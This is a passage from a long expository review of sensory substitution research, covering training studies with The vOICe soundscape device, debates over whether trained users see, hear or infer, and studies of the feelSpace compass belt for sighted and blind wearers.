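Participants could also have beaten chance on the new shapes without recognising them. When the right answer was a new shape, three of the five pictures were new, so a participant who could tell only that the sound was unfamiliar could rule out the two old pictures and guess among the rest, which would give 33%. The score of the group with swapped axes was only just significantly above the 20% expected from pure guessing, and would not have been significantly above 33%. The control group evidently gained nothing from this strategy, but its plain tones may have been harder to recognise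 as new. Kucinkas and colleagues acknowledge that single tones were harder to tell apart, and that they could instead have given the control group real soundscapes paired with the wrong pictures. That would have been a fairer comparison for the familiar shapes.

Participants needed extra time for new shapes, which suggests that they were working the answers out. In the questionnaire afterwards, 19 people described using pitch to find a position, and 12 described forming a mental image, as the researchers had encouraged them to do. All the participants could see, so they may have been translating sounds into imagined sights.

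### Does the code need to feel natural?

Kucinkas and colleagues found no reliable difference between the standard code and the code with swapped axes, so they concluded that learning does not depend much on people's tendency to associate high notes with high positions. This association does seem to give the standard code an advantage at the outset. In 2015, Stiles and Shimojo had reached a different result with untrained people. According to Kucinkas and colleagues' summary, these novices found some versions of the code intuitive but did significantly worse when the axes were swapped in the same way, so that the scan ran from top to bottom with high notes on the right.

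Both results could be right. An existing association would help most when a listener has no other guidance, and half an hour of examples and feedback could make up for the lack of it. But the experiments also used different images. Stiles and Shimojo's paper concerns visual textures, while Kucinkas and colleagues used letters and simple shapes. In their final test, the group with the standard code scored almost nine percentage points higher than the group with swapped axes. This gap was not statistically significant, but with about 20 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real advantage of that size. I would be surprised if the axes made no difference to beginners.

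For someone who plans to use a device for years, performance after long practice matters more than early performance. The vOICe's *Image to Sound Mapping*, on Meijer's website, warns that following listeners' intuitions may not give the best performance after long practice. Half an hour of training is too short to test this. It is also unclear whether people who have never seen make the same associations, so a code that feels natural to a sighted student may be no easier for them to learn.

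### Does better teaching help?

In *Early acquisition efficiency in visual-to-auditory sensory substitution*, Moon, Park and colleagues (2026) kept the code the same and varied the teaching. Over two weeks, 63 blindfolded sighted adults attended six sessions and learned 23 categories of basic shapes. Their device used the same principle as The vOICe. It scanned a picture of only 8 rows and 8 columns from left to right in one second, with pitches from 80 to 7,600 hertz.

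The 32 people in the control group started with all 23 shapes in the first session. The 31 people in the structured group started with 8, reached 16 in the second session, spent the third on review, and added the rest in the fourth. They also compared similar shapes side by side and took frequent quizzes that mixed old and new material.

The structured group spent an average of 52.7 minutes on the learning exercises, compared with 62.5 minutes for the control group. In the first four sessions, their correct answers came 3.8 seconds after the sound ended, compared with 5.1 seconds for the control group. Their accuracy during learning was not clearly better, although they recognised more shapes in the formal tests, according to an earlier report on the same experiment.

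It is unclear which part of the teaching helped. The structured group heard about 18 examples a minute, and the control group about 15. When Moon and colleagues adjusted for this, the difference in speed shrank to about a third of its original size and was no longer statistically significant. Denser practice may therefore explain much of the benefit, but the researchers did not vary it independently. They also did not choose these measures as their main outcomes before the experiment, so the result needs to be replicated.

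Even with the better teaching, people needed almost four seconds to name a basic shape from a picture with 64 pixels. That is fast enough for an exercise, but much slower than a sighted person recognises a square. Listeners can learn more with longer training. In their second experiment, Kim and Zatorre gave sighted people 18 hours of instruction over three weeks, using much more complex pictures. According to Kucinkas and colleagues, those participants learned to recognise soundscapes accurately even when what the sounds represented varied in position, orientation and size.

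### What blind listeners have achieved

The strongest results come from blind people with far more practice. Striem-Amit, Guendelman and Amedi (2012), in *‘Visual’ Acuity of the Congenitally Blind Using Visual-to-Auditory Sensory Substitution*, studied nine adults, eight blind from birth and one from very early in life. Each worked one-to-one with a trainer for two hours a week over several months, for a total of 32.5 to 101 hours (73 on average). They practised on hundreds of still pictures of shapes, letters, body postures, everyday objects, textures, faces and houses, and also used a camera mounted on glasses to explore the room around them.

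Striem-Amit and colleagues then gave them a version of an optician's eye test. The listener heard the soundscape of a letter E and pressed a key to show whether its limbs pointed up, down, left or right. Each size came up 16 times before the letters got smaller. The researchers defined acuity as the smallest size at which the listener got more than 60% right, where guessing would give 25%.

In an eye test, a score of 20/400 means that someone has to stand 20 feet away to read a letter that a person with normal sight could read from 400 feet. The nine listeners scored between 20/200 and 20/600, and five of them did better than 20/400, which was the World Health Organization's threshold for blindness. All nine did better than the best results that Striem-Amit and colleagues could find for the tongue display (20/860) and for an electronic implant in the retina (20/1000), although both technologies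 have developed since.

These scores are impressive, but they don't mean five blind people could see as well as someone with poor eyesight. Listeners could replay each soundscape until they answered, and took about nine seconds on average. They also knew the answer was one of four directions, and had practised the task for an hour with larger letters.

The geometry of the test raises another difficulty. The camera took in 66 degrees from one metre away, so its picture covered about 1.3 metres with roughly 25,000 pixels. At the 20/200 size, the letter was 15 millimetres high, which by my rough calculation is only two or three pixels. An E has three limbs and two gaps, so a picture needs at least five rows of pixels to show them separately. A listener who passed at that size was probably using a coarser cue, such as which side of a small blob was brighter, rather than hearing the letter's shape.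 Using such a cue is a real skill, and people may use similar cues in ordinary eye tests.

Haigh, Brown and colleagues (2013), in *How well do you see what you hear?*, point out that the participants were both blind and highly trained, so their scores could reflect the resolution of the device, their expertise, or brain changes that follow from blindness. Striem-Amit and colleagues did not run the letter test on a sighted group, but they trained a few sighted people less extensively and report that these people had no difficulty learning the code. Moon and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which blind and blindfolded sighted people did about equally well on particular recognition tasks. These results make it less likely that only people who have been blind for years can use such a device, but they don't show how high a sighted person could score after 73 hours of training. Levy-Tzedek,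 Riemer and Amedi (2014), in *Color improves “visual” acuity via sound*, tested blind and sighted people with EyeMusic, a related device that adds colour to the code.

The evidence on objects and faces is less precise. The vOICe's website quotes a 2005 *New Scientist* report on preliminary tests of a device that Meijer designed. After spending a couple of hours touching the objects or learning what they were, people could tell plants from statues and crosses from circles. These shapes are very different, and a listener could tell a plant from a statue by the texture of the sound alone.

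Striem-Amit and colleagues describe harder tasks that people managed during training. Their participants could copy the posture of a person standing a few metres away and avoid obstacles in crowded corridors. One woman, who was blind from birth and had trained for 61 hours, could identify emotional expressions on a live face. The researchers filmed her doing this, which shows that she sometimes succeeded. However, they give no error rates for any of these activities, so we don't know how often she would have failed with unfamiliar people. The small study of sound-encoded faces mentioned earlier tested early-blind people more formally, but it was mainly designed to measure brain activity.

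### From the laboratory to the street

Most of these experiments used a bright shape on a plain background, and listeners had plenty of time. A street is much harder because almost every column of the picture contains several things at once, so the listener hears one dense chord after another. Hamilton-Fletcher and Chan (2021), in *Auditory Scene Analysis Principles Improve Image Reconstruction Abilities of Novice Vision-to-Audio Sensory*, note that users have trouble identifying or following several simultaneous sounds. Meijer had expected part of this problem, having calculated that a small bright object on a dark background would be easier to detect than a small dark object on a bright one, because the bright background's many notes interfere with each other.

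Speed also matters more outdoors. At a normal walking pace, a person covers more than a metre during a single scan. If she needs several more seconds to interpret the sound, she may reach an obstacle before she recognises it.

The device also uses hearing, which blind people rely on to get around. They listen for traffic, voices and the echoes of their own footsteps. Tony Heyes, who developed a sonar aid called the Sonic Pathfinder in the 1980s, therefore wanted to give the user as little information as possible. His device normally signals only the nearest object, with a tone that falls as the user approaches, and he intended it for use alongside a cane. White and colleagues take the opposite view, that a device should send the whole picture. The whole picture is clearly better for recognising an unfamiliar object on a table, but Heyes's approach seems to me better for crossing a busy road.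 As a partial remedy, Striem-Amit and colleagues suggest sending the soundscape through the bones of the skull, which leaves the ears uncovered.

Few of these results have carried over into daily life, and training is a bigger obstacle than cost. Striem-Amit and colleagues put the price of a complete setup at about $200 in 2012, and the software was free for blind users, but 73 hours with a personal trainer is far more than most people could arrange. According to The vOICe's website, its potential for blind people and the limits on what they can learn to hear remain largely unknown or anecdotal. The developer's modest assessment agrees with Loomis and colleagues' conclusion that no such device is yet reliable enough for general everyday use.

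Some people use The vOICe at home. The vOICe's *Artificial Synesthesia for Synthetic Vision* reproduces a message from a regular user who one day used her headphones to listen to a CD instead. She had no trouble while she stood still, but she stumbled into walls and tables when she walked around, and she wrote that "it was like being blinded again". She took this as a sign of how much she had come to depend on the soundscapes. But music in both ears would also have covered the echoes and other sounds that help a blind person move through a room. Finding out which loss mattered would require watching experienced users walk through the same rooms with the device on, with their ears free, and with music playing.

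## Do trained users see, feel, hear or infer?

The woman who walked into tables while listening to a CD had come to rely on her soundscapes. Her story doesn't show whether the device let her see the tables, hear where they were, or quickly infer from the sounds that something was in the way.

Briscoe lists five things that training with a sensory substitution device might produce. The table pairs each with evidence that would favour it.

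| What training might produce | Evidence that would favour it |
|---|---|
| A wider range for touch or hearing, so that the user feels or hears the shapes of distant things | The experience keeps the character of touch or sound, even in experts |
| Restored sight | People who have never seen report visual experiences |
| A new modality | Users independently describe experiences that resemble neither sense |
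| Mental images of the scene | People with memories of sight have an advantage, and looking at or picturing something else interferes |
| Fast inferences from the signal | Performance depends heavily on attention and on what the user already knows |

These possibilities can overlap. A user might visualize a cup and also infer from that mental image that the cup is within reach. Briscoe adds that the answer may depend on the device and on whether the user has ever been able to see.

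Part of the dispute is about what makes an experience visual. If a sense is defined by its receptors, users of the vibrating chair are feeling, because the signal enters through the skin. They are doing something closer to seeing if what matters is the kind of information they get, such as the shape of an object across the room. In *Multisensory and spatial processes in sensory substitution* (Auvray, 2019), Auvray recalls that she and Erik Myin examined seven such criteria and found that together they favoured neither touch nor vision.

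### The argument from cortical deference

The best-known philosophical argument that trained users see comes from Hurley and Noë, in *Neural Plasticity and Consciousness*. It starts with cases where an area of cortex begins to receive signals from an unusual source. For example, when some people who have lost an arm are touched on the face, they feel it on the missing arm as well as on the face. Signals from the face seem to have spread into the cortex that used to serve the arm, yet activity there still feels like touch on the arm. Hurley and Noë call this cortical dominance, because activity in the area still produces the same kind of experience, whatever causes it.

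In cortical deference, the experience takes its character from the new source of input instead. Hurley and Noë's main human example is Braille reading by people who have been blind from an early age, which activates their visual cortex. When a magnetic pulse disrupts that activity, these readers make mistakes and miss dots or feel dots that are not there. The same sort of pulse disturbs sight in sighted people but does not affect their touch. So in the blind readers, the visual cortex seems to contribute to an experience of touch.

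Hurley and Noë then ask why some areas defer and others don't. Age at the time of the change seems to them an incomplete answer, partly because some people born without arms still have phantom arms. They suggest that it depends on how the signals change as the person moves. As Briscoe explains their argument, the signal from the vibrating chair's camera reaches the cortical area for touch, but it changes with the user's movements just as a visual image would. The touch area therefore defers to this visual input, and the user's experience becomes like vision.

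It is hard to say what counts as a new source. In an experiment with newborn ferrets, which Hurley and Noë also discuss, surgeons redirected nerves from the eye to the brain's hearing areas. Those areas then received signals from a new source, and the animals later responded to light as light and not as sound. In the chair, the touch area still gets its signals from the skin through the same nerves, and only the camera controlling the stimulation is new. Hurley and Noë can say that the source has changed because they consider the whole loop of movement and stimulation. A critic who thinks that only the wiring matters has no reason to expect deference here.

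### Two users who reported seeing

Some people who use The vOICe say they see with it. *Visual experiences in the blind induced by an auditory sensory substitution device* (Ward and Meijer, 2010) describes two blind users whose detailed visual experiences developed within months of intensive use and kept changing over several years. Both could once see, and Ward and Meijer thought the experiences probably drew on that earlier sight, including knowledge of shapes and visual perspective.

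The woman who exclaimed "It is sight!" goes by the initials PF. In a longer message, reproduced in Meijer's (2013) slides, she wrote that using the device was "definitely like looking at a black and white TV show". She added that without it she perceived a grey fog of light through a small slit in her left eye. This makes her a better witness in one way, since she could compare what the device gave her with current visual experience. But it also makes her case weak evidence about people who see no light.

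If revived memories explain such reports, as Deroy and Auvray think possible, PF could be having a visual experience in the full sense, but the device would prompt it and supply only part of it. Researchers could test this by showing users unfamiliar objects and asking them to describe details they could not fill in from memory. The study had only two participants, and one of its two authors invented the device, so it is best treated as evidence that such experiences can happen. It cannot show how common they are, or that someone blind from birth could have them.

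### Is it a kind of synaesthesia?

Ward and Meijer also noted that the link between sound and sight, once established, also occurred when users were not wearing the device. They compared this to synaesthesia, a condition in which one kind of stimulus regularly triggers a second kind of experience. Some people with it, for instance, see a colour whenever they hear a particular word.

Ward and Wright developed the comparison in 2014, arguing that experienced users keep the sound or touch and gain something like sight in addition. Hurley and Noë leave less room for the original sensation, because they think activity in the brain's touch area takes on the character of vision. If Ward and Wright are right, an ordinary sound that resembles a soundscape closely enough should also give an experienced user a visual experience. Researchers can test this prediction without a camera.

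Auvray reports that she and a colleague compared device use with inborn synaesthesia on four standard criteria. One stimulus must set off a second experience, and the pairing must be peculiar to the person, automatic and stable over time. Device use fits the second criterion badly, because everyone who learns The vOICe learns that high notes mean high positions, whereas Wednesday may be yellow for one synaesthete and green for another. A user who pictures a rising line may also be right about what is in front of her, while a synaesthete's yellow gives her no information about Wednesday. Auvray concludes that device use is closer to the associations most people share, such as linking high notes with small or bright things.

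Research on synaesthesia offers an example of how to test whether a reported experience is perceptual. Hurley and Noë describe a display of 2s in which some mirror-image 5s formed a pattern. Most people could not see the pattern, but it stood out at once to synaesthetes who saw the two digits in different colours. An equivalent test for The vOICe would use a figure that is easy to spot by looking and hard to find by listening. If PF found it quickly, there would be evidence for her claim to see besides her own description.

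### A pulse to the visual cortex

*Transcranial magnetic stimulation of the visual cortex induces somatotopically organized qualia* (Kupers, Fumal and colleagues, 2006) examined more directly what activity in the visual cortex feels like. The participants were blind people and blindfolded sighted people who had trained with the tongue display, for one week according to Briscoe. The two groups performed the task with the display equally well. The researchers then held a magnetic coil against the back of each person's head, over the visual cortex, and used brief pulses to trigger activity there while nothing was stimulating the tongue.

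The sighted participants saw flashes of light, while some of the blind participants felt tingling on the tongue. When the researchers moved the coil, the strength, extent and position of the tingling changed, so parts of the visual cortex seemed to correspond to parts of the tongue. According to Deroy and Auvray, nobody had reported such sensations before the training. Afterwards, three of the eight people who had been blind from early in life and one of the five who had lost their sight later reported them.

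Nine of the thirteen blind participants felt no tingling, so the experiment doesn't show that a week's training makes visual cortex activity feel like touch for everyone. But the other four did feel it, which is enough to show that activity in the visual cortex need not feel visual. Briscoe also mentions evidence that blind Braille readers feel touches on their fingertips when experimenters stimulate this area, so the effect is probably not limited to the tongue display.

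Oddly, this result is an example of cortical deference. In these four people, activity in the visual cortex took on the character of touch, which was its new source of input. Hurley and Noë's general idea therefore comes out well, while their claim about sensory substitution does not. They needed the touch area to defer to vision, and the experiment found the visual area deferring to touch. (Later writers, including Auvray, have added to the confusion by using "deference thesis" as a name for the view that device users see.)

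Hurley and Noë could reply that a pulse from a coil is unrelated to the user's own movements, which on their theory give an experience its visual character. But sighted participants saw flashes even though their pulses were equally unrelated to movement, which weakens this reply. Hurley and Noë could also reasonably argue that a week is a short time to master a new set of sensorimotor contingencies. Kupers and colleagues stimulated only the visual cortex, so they did not directly test what activity in the touch area feels like during skilled use.

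Briscoe reads the result as support for the first possibility in the table, an extension of touch. He distinguishes how an experience feels from what it is about. The tingling shows that the experience still feels like touch in some respects. But skilled users learn the shapes and positions of objects at a distance, which people normally do by looking. A user could therefore have an experience that feels like touch but is about a cup on the far side of a table.

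Another experiment seems to suggest that some trained users see. In *Recruitment of Occipital Cortex during Sensory Substitution Training Linked to Subjective Experience*, Ortiz and colleagues (2011) trained 18 blind people and 10 blindfolded sighted people intensively for three months to identify geometric figures by touch with a stimulation device. Seven of the blind participants said, without prompting, that they saw flashes of light that matched the touches. Scalp electrodes picked up activity over the visual cortex in these seven, but not in the eleven blind participants who saw no flashes. None of the sighted participants reported anything visual.

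The participants' histories make the two experiments easier to reconcile. Deroy and Auvray describe the people who saw flashes as late-blind, and they know of no such change in anyone blind from birth. A brain area that once processed sight may still produce flashes when touch activates it, whereas in someone who never saw, the same area may process touch. This can't be a strict rule, because one late-blind person in the earlier experiment felt tingling. Seeing flashes that match a touch is also much less than seeing a triangle, so seven people could all have had real visual sensations and still have recognised the figures entirely by touch.

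### What activity in the visual cortex can show

Many studies report activity in the visual cortex during device use, but this is not necessarily evidence that users see. Deroy and Auvray summarise one of the more informative experiments, by Amedi and colleagues in 2007. Expert users of The vOICe, some blind and some sighted, recognised objects from soundscapes while a scanner recorded their brain activity. The researchers were interested in a region at the side of the visual cortex that normally responds when people recognise an object by sight or touch.

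The region became active when the experts used the soundscapes to work out an object's shape. It did not respond in the same way to the sounds that objects typically make, so recognising an object by ear does not explain the activity. The response was also missing when people learned to associate particular soundscapes with particular objects without extracting the shapes, so a soundscape bringing an object to mind does not explain it either.

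The comparison with memorised pairs matters most here. Two people might both hear a soundscape and correctly answer "cup", one because she heard the cup's outline in it and the other because she had learned that this sound goes with cups. The scans suggest that their brains would do different things. The experiment is therefore good evidence that skilled users recover shape from the sound, but no evidence that they see it, because the same region responds when a person feels a cup in the dark.

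Later studies found a similar match between regions and tasks. According to Auvray, when people blind from birth recognised human silhouettes with The vOICe, they activated a region that in sighted people responds more to bodies than to other objects. When they recognised letters, they activated one associated with written words. The review *Neural Pathways Conveying Novisual Information to the Visual Cortex* reports that judging form and judging motion with the tongue display also involve different visual areas. Amedi's group concludes that the brain is organised largely by task, and that a region can perform its task with information from any sense. If they are right, the name "visual cortex" is misleading, and activity there is weak evidence for a visual experience.

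Mental imagery could also explain the activity, at least in people who can see or once could. A blindfolded student might activate her visual cortex by picturing what the sounds represent. *Crossmodal Recruitment of the Ventral Visual Stream in Congenital Blindness* argues that such imagery can't account for its own results with the tongue display. After training, only the blind participants showed a response in several parts of the visual cortex, and they had never seen anything they could picture. This rules out remembered sights, but not spatial images built up from touch, which people born blind can form and which Briscoe's fourth possibility also covers.

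Most of the scans also don't show that the training changed anything. Auvray points to one study, by Kim and Zatorre in 2011, that compared brain activity in the same people over time. The correlations between activity in different regions changed, but activity in the visual cortex did not increase. Training may therefore have used existing connections, and a single scan after training is not enough evidence to claim that a device "rewires" the brain in a few weeks.

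An active brain region may not be contributing to the task. The way to find out is to see what happens when it stops working. *Sensitive and critical periods in visual sensory deprivation* cites a blind expert Braille reader who lost the ability to read after a stroke damaged her visual cortex on both sides, so the area was essential for her. Silson, Gouws and colleagues (2022) found the opposite in a man with very poor sight who could read both Braille and highly magnified print. Parts of his visual cortex responded when Braille characters touched his finger, but disrupting those parts did not affect his ability to tell the characters apart. Even when disruption does impair performance, it shows only that the region contributes to the task, not what the person experiences.

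### A code like reading

Deroy and Auvray propose that using a device is more like reading than seeing or feeling. They think both sides of the debate about whether users see or feel are mistaken in assuming that using a device is a form of perceiving.

A child who is learning to read can already get from the sound of "cup" to its meaning. Reading gives her a second route to that meaning, from the shape of the letters, and it builds on the first. She has learned a code, and her eyes, which already worked, detect no new kind of property. Similarly, a beginner with The vOICe has intact hearing and already knows what cups are and what shape they have. She learns a code that takes her from certain sounds to things she could already recognise in another way. With practice she stops noticing the steps, as readers do.

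This helps explain several findings that don't fit well with the idea of a new sense. Training usually combines exploration with explicit rules, much as children learn to read through practice and instruction. Prior knowledge also matters a great deal, as it did for people in the vibrating chair who had never learned the shapes of printed letters.

If the proposal is right, users should miss a small change in the soundscape of a familiar object, just as readers often take "jugde" for "judge" because they recognize the whole word and overlook the detail. Users faced with a complex scene should also go back to picking out one feature at a time, as novice readers go back to single letters when they meet a long or unknown word. Deroy and Auvray recommend studying users' mistakes, which most experiments record only as wrong answers.

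Automatic responses are weak evidence that trained users perceive the signal rather than read it, because fluent reading is automatic too. *Training-induced plasticity enables visualizing sounds with a visual-to-auditory conversion device* (Pesnot Lerousseau, Arnold and Auvray, 2021) reports an experiment in which people tried to recognise soundscapes of lines while looking at lines that ran in the same or a different direction. The lines on the screen affected their responses only after training. The researchers take this to mean that trained people visualise the sounds, though Auvray, who had described the experiment two years earlier, leaves open whether the interference occurs in vision or at a later stage that handles shape from any sense.

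Distal attribution is harder for the reading view to explain. Something similar happens in reading, when a reader stops noticing the ink and attends to the meaning. But reading the word "cup" does not make someone perceive a cup to her left, whereas a trained user may point at one. Deroy and Auvray reply that the evidence comes mostly from users' descriptions and needs better tests. In 2012 that was a fair reply to the claim that sensations leave the skin, but Siegle and Warren's experiment with a single motor had already provided evidence against slow, deliberate decoding. A defender of the reading view could still say that the decoding had become fast and unconscious, but then it is difficult to say how it differs from perception.

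The users who learned to judge depth are a further problem for Deroy and Auvray's view that a device gives access to things the person could already recognise by an existing route. People blind from birth already had the concept of distance, but they had no such route for the way objects shrink in a picture as they move away. They still learned to use this cue. Deroy and Auvray call the result somewhat surprising and say their comparison works best for devices like The vOICe, whose code is less direct than a picture drawn on the skin. Their account may fit The vOICe better than the chair.

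Deroy and Auvray's strongest claim is that the limits of these devices are intrinsic. They think better equipment would never bring users close to natural perception, because the main obstacle is having to learn a translation code. Engineers tend to blame coarse displays and short training instead. As evidence, Deroy and Auvray note that users are slower and less accurate than people using an ordinary sense, and that nobody has shown that users can follow several objects at once, as sighted people can.

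Fluent readers can get through a page faster than anyone could speak it, so a learned code can become very efficient. Reading is therefore a poor model for a low limit on performance. Fluent readers have also practised daily for years, starting in childhood, far more than even the listeners in Striem-Amit's experiment. The skin's poor resolution and the ear's difficulty with many simultaneous notes are better reasons to expect a permanent gap than the need to learn a code. Deroy and Auvray are right that nobody has shown that more training would close the gap, but no experiment has given adults nearly as much practice as readers get.

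In her later work, Auvray gives the senses a larger part, describing device use as a mixture of hearing or touch, vision and thought, in proportions that vary with the person and the task. An earlier experiment had already suggested this. Many blindfolded sighted people said that using The vOICe was more like seeing when they were locating an object and more like hearing when they were identifying one. A few said that it was like having sonar, the closest these studies come to a report of a new modality. In the experiment with lines, people's descriptions of what the device was like also varied with how good their hearing was. Auvray suggests that a musician might rely more on the sounds themselves and have a mostly auditory experience. Two people could therefore get the same score with the same device while one pictures the scene and the other listens to it.

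## Does wearing a compass belt change how people perceive space?

PF may have been drawing on memories of sight when she said she could see with The vOICe. Memory can't explain a new percept of magnetic north in the same way, because people have no known sense organ for it. Since 2005, Peter König's group at the University of Osnabrück has been giving people a belt that signals north and studying what changes after they wear it for weeks.

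### What the belt tells its wearer

Different versions of the group's feelSpace belt have had 13, 16 or 30 vibrators. Only the vibrator closest to north buzzes, because early wearers found it irritating when several buzzed at once. If the wearer faces $\theta$ degrees clockwise from north, she feels the buzz $\theta$ degrees anticlockwise from her navel. The buzz stays on the north side of her body as she turns, and at the same point on her waist if she walks without turning.

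The belt therefore gives her a direction, but not her location or any information about her surroundings. A direction is useful because people lose track of their turns. Suppose she misjudges each turn by about 5 degrees, sometimes too much and sometimes too little. After $n$ turns, her typical error in heading is $5\sqrt{n}$ degrees, or 20 degrees after 16 turns. A belt with 30 vibrators has one every 12 degrees, so if the compass is accurate, the signal is never more than 6 degrees off, however many turns she makes. She needs less help over short distances because the balance organs of the inner ear also register turns, but they are reliable for only about 30 seconds.

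In 2005 Nagel, Carl and colleagues reported the first results in *Beyond sensory substitution*. Their participants wore the belt during all their waking hours for six weeks. According to *Sensory augmentation for the blind*, half of them developed a kind of perception they had not known before, and the belt improved their performance on several navigation tasks. It also affected how quickly their nystagmus adapted. Nystagmus is an involuntary eye movement that occurs, for example, when the body spins. People don't decide how quickly it adapts, so this suggests that the participants processed some of the belt's signal without deliberate thought. It doesn't show what they experienced, and half of them reported no new perception.

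### A blind man who navigated better

R.B., the late-blind man whom Kärcher and colleagues trained, wore the belt for about eight hours a day over six weeks. The researchers introduced him to six landmarks in a park, where he wore the belt, and six beside a lake, where he did not. At each landmark, they asked him to turn and face the others.

His typical error in the park was about half his error at the lake. He had this advantage from the first session, and it did not grow with practice, so he was probably applying what he already knew about compass directions. In the fifth session, he wore the belt at the lake for the first time, and his error fell to about the level in the park, though not at the first landmark he visited. He could not work out where the other five landmarks were just from knowing where north was, so he had to correct his mental map as he walked.

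Kärcher and colleagues also led him along eight complicated paths in a large hall while he kept four numbers in mind, and then asked him to walk straight back to the start. Before training, the belt made no significant difference. After six weeks, he set off in a more accurate direction when he wore it, but this benefit had disappeared four weeks after the study ended. Although they come from one man walking eight paths, these results suggest that he had learned to use the signal without giving it his full attention, and that he lost the skill when he stopped practising.

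R.B. nevertheless denied that his experience of space had changed. In the second half of the study, he no longer needed effort to use the signal, and he said he had to concentrate to notice the belt at all. Yet he still perceived the information as vibration. On the scale Nagel and colleagues proposed, he reached sub-cognitive integration but not a new modality. He also underestimated his own improvement, telling the researchers they would probably find little difference between his walks with and without the belt.

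His opinion of the belt changed during the study too. For the first three weeks, he rated his agreement that it made unfamiliar places much easier to navigate at 5 out of 5. By the fifth week, his rating was 2, because he had realised that knowing where north was helped little if he knew nothing else about a place. He found the belt more useful for checking his mental maps of familiar places. With it, he corrected one of his directions by 20 degrees and could feel a slight curve in a path at his campsite. He also took diagonal short cuts that he would normally have avoided for fear of getting lost.

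### Seven weeks of reports and recordings

The next study had almost the opposite result. *The experience of new sensorimotor contingencies by sensory augmentation* (Kaspar, König and colleagues, 2014) describes what the participants experienced, and *Learning New Sensorimotor Contingencies* (König, Schumann and colleagues, 2016) adds measurements of their sleep, brain activity and navigation. Nine healthy adults wore the belt for seven weeks and five healthy controls did not, all aged 19 to 32. The researchers chose highly motivated people who spent a lot of time outdoors and were good at observing and describing their own experience.

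Both groups practised finding their way outdoors for an average of 1.57 hours a day and joined a supervised outing each week. The researchers asked the wearers to explore the belt's signal, the controls to notice how they navigated, and everyone to pay attention to how they perceived space.

Eight of the nine wearers said they had developed a new perception of space, and none of the controls did. The wearers described changes in how they perceived places and objects, but did not report sensing a magnetic field. Some noticed how objects lined up with the compass directions, as if this were a new feature of the objects, and many felt their mental maps had grown. In the sixth week, one wrote that space was "getting wider and deeper", because landmarks out of sight had become part of what they perceived around them.

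Kaspar and colleagues report that, for some wearers, the buzz itself also became more like spatial information over time. As early as the second week, one wearer perceived it as a pointer towards north or towards places such as the university or a desk at home. The belt signals only north, so this wearer must have combined that direction with knowledge of where the desk was. It is unclear from the description whether the combining was part of the perception or a quick inference.

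The weekly questionnaires included a group of questions about space, such as how well people could judge the way streets related to one another and whether they always knew where they were in relation to home. The wearers' ratings on these questions rose by 0.11 points a week on a five-point scale, or about two-thirds of a point between the first week and the seventh, while the controls' ratings barely changed. The wearers' ratings rose more than twice as fast on a second group of questions, which dealt with the vibration. But one of these asked whether they still felt vibration after taking the belt off, so the rise doesn't simply measure how far the vibration had turned into a sense of space.

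Despite these reports, the wearers did not become significantly better at finding their way back to a starting point. König and colleagues led them along winding paths while they memorised numbers, in a test similar to the one Kärcher and colleagues had used with R.B. Before training, people in both groups did slightly worse with the belt switched on. After training, the wearers did slightly better with it on, but the difference was too small to rule out chance. The researchers point out that the paths were only 19 to 22 metres long and took less than a minute, so people could have relied on their inner ears. That explanation is reasonable, and a group of nine is also too small to reliably detect a modest improvement. R.B. improved without reporting a new perception, whereas these wearers reported one without a demonstrable improvement, so neither result can be reliably inferred from the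 other.

The sleep recordings are only slightly more informative. Earlier research had linked learning practical skills to more REM sleep, the stage in which people dream most vividly. In the eight wearers whose recordings the researchers used, REM sleep increased on the first night after they started wearing the belt and later returned to its original level. The researchers had also predicted an increase in one kind of brain rhythm during sleep, but it decreased. They suggested that this might reflect extra processing of touch and movement, and cited a similar result from a study of sensory substitution. Their explanation may be right, but they proposed it after seeing the data. The increase in REM sleep suggests that the first day with the belt affected the wearers, though a day of constant buzzing might disturb sleep even if they learned nothing from it.

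During the brain scans, participants lay still and moved through a simple virtual world, with a belt on for half the trials. After seven weeks, activity in some areas that help to plan movement had decreased. An area involved in touch no longer responded more strongly when the belt was on than when it was off, as could well happen once a signal is familiar. But the overall change between the first scan and the second did not differ significantly between the wearers and the controls, so doing the same task twice could explain it. These scans are therefore not good evidence that wearing the belt changed anyone's brain.

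### More blind wearers

Brandebusemeyer, Luther and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of a Vibrotactile Belt on Emotionally Challenging Everyday Situations of the Blind*, gave the belt to eleven blind people for seven weeks. Five had been blind from birth and six had lost their sight later. Their average age was 54, and all were active, had received mobility training and knew the compass directions. The belt had a second setting for crossing roads. The wearer first faced the other side and felt a pulse at the navel. If she drifted off course, the pulse moved left or right to show how far.

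The wearers felt less discomfort and more confidence when finding their way, and felt safer in various outdoor situations. Because of the pandemic, only five could take part in tests of walking straight, turning through angles and taking short cuts. Brandebusemeyer and colleagues say these tests point towards an intuitive understanding of the belt, a suitably cautious conclusion for so few people.

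Confidence is valuable to blind travellers even without a new percept, because many blind people avoid trips when getting there is stressful. The belt also leaves the hands free for a cane and the ears free for traffic, which is a clear advantage over The vOICe. But the study had no comparison group, and people who agree to test an aid for seven weeks may become more confident simply because they go out more.

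The researchers' affiliations include feelSpace GmbH, which sells the belt, and feelSpace's *Cooperation and Research* says the company's founders took part in the belt research. I would give more weight to a replication by people with no stake in the product, though this connection doesn't make the results wrong.

Prior knowledge seems to matter a great deal, as it did for the participant who had to learn the compass directions before the belt was any use. König and colleagues report that the benefit to a congenitally blind wearer also depended on the navigation strategy that person chose, and that training in a more suitable strategy greatly increased the benefit.

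Wearers also differ in what they notice when they take the belt off. R.B. noticed no loss in his sense of direction in the evenings. Another wearer, Mr Wächter, felt lost when his experiment ended, according to Nautilus. He may have been missing a percept, or a convenient aid he had stopped thinking about, as a driver can feel lost without satellite navigation.

### Learning a virtual town

Schmidt, König and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Spatial Knowledge Acquisition through Sensory Augmentation*, tested navigation over distances where the inner ear would be less help. Twenty-seven people wore the belt in everyday life for six weeks, for about nine hours a day, including more than two hours of active training. They then explored a virtual town in five half-hour sessions, with the belt signalling a fixed virtual north. Participants turned their bodies to turn in the town and used a controller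 to move forward. Twenty-six controls explored the same town for the same time without a belt or the six weeks of training.

The researchers then gave everyone four tasks. The belt group did better on all of them:

| Task | Belt group's advantage (difference between medians) | Belt during the test |
|---|---|---|
| Point north | 80° smaller error | Off |
| Point to other buildings | 9.8° smaller error | On |
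| Put a building back: direction | 8.1° smaller error | On |
| Put a building back: distance | 21.7 m smaller error | On |
| Put a building back: which way it faced | 27.6° smaller error | On |
| Find the way to a building | 43.9 seconds faster | On |

The first result is less impressive than it looks, because nobody had told the controls where north was, and people who point at random are off by 90 degrees on average. The belt group had clearly learned which way north was and could remember it with the belt off. But as one of the paper's reviewers noted, they could have done this by remembering which landmarks lay to the north.

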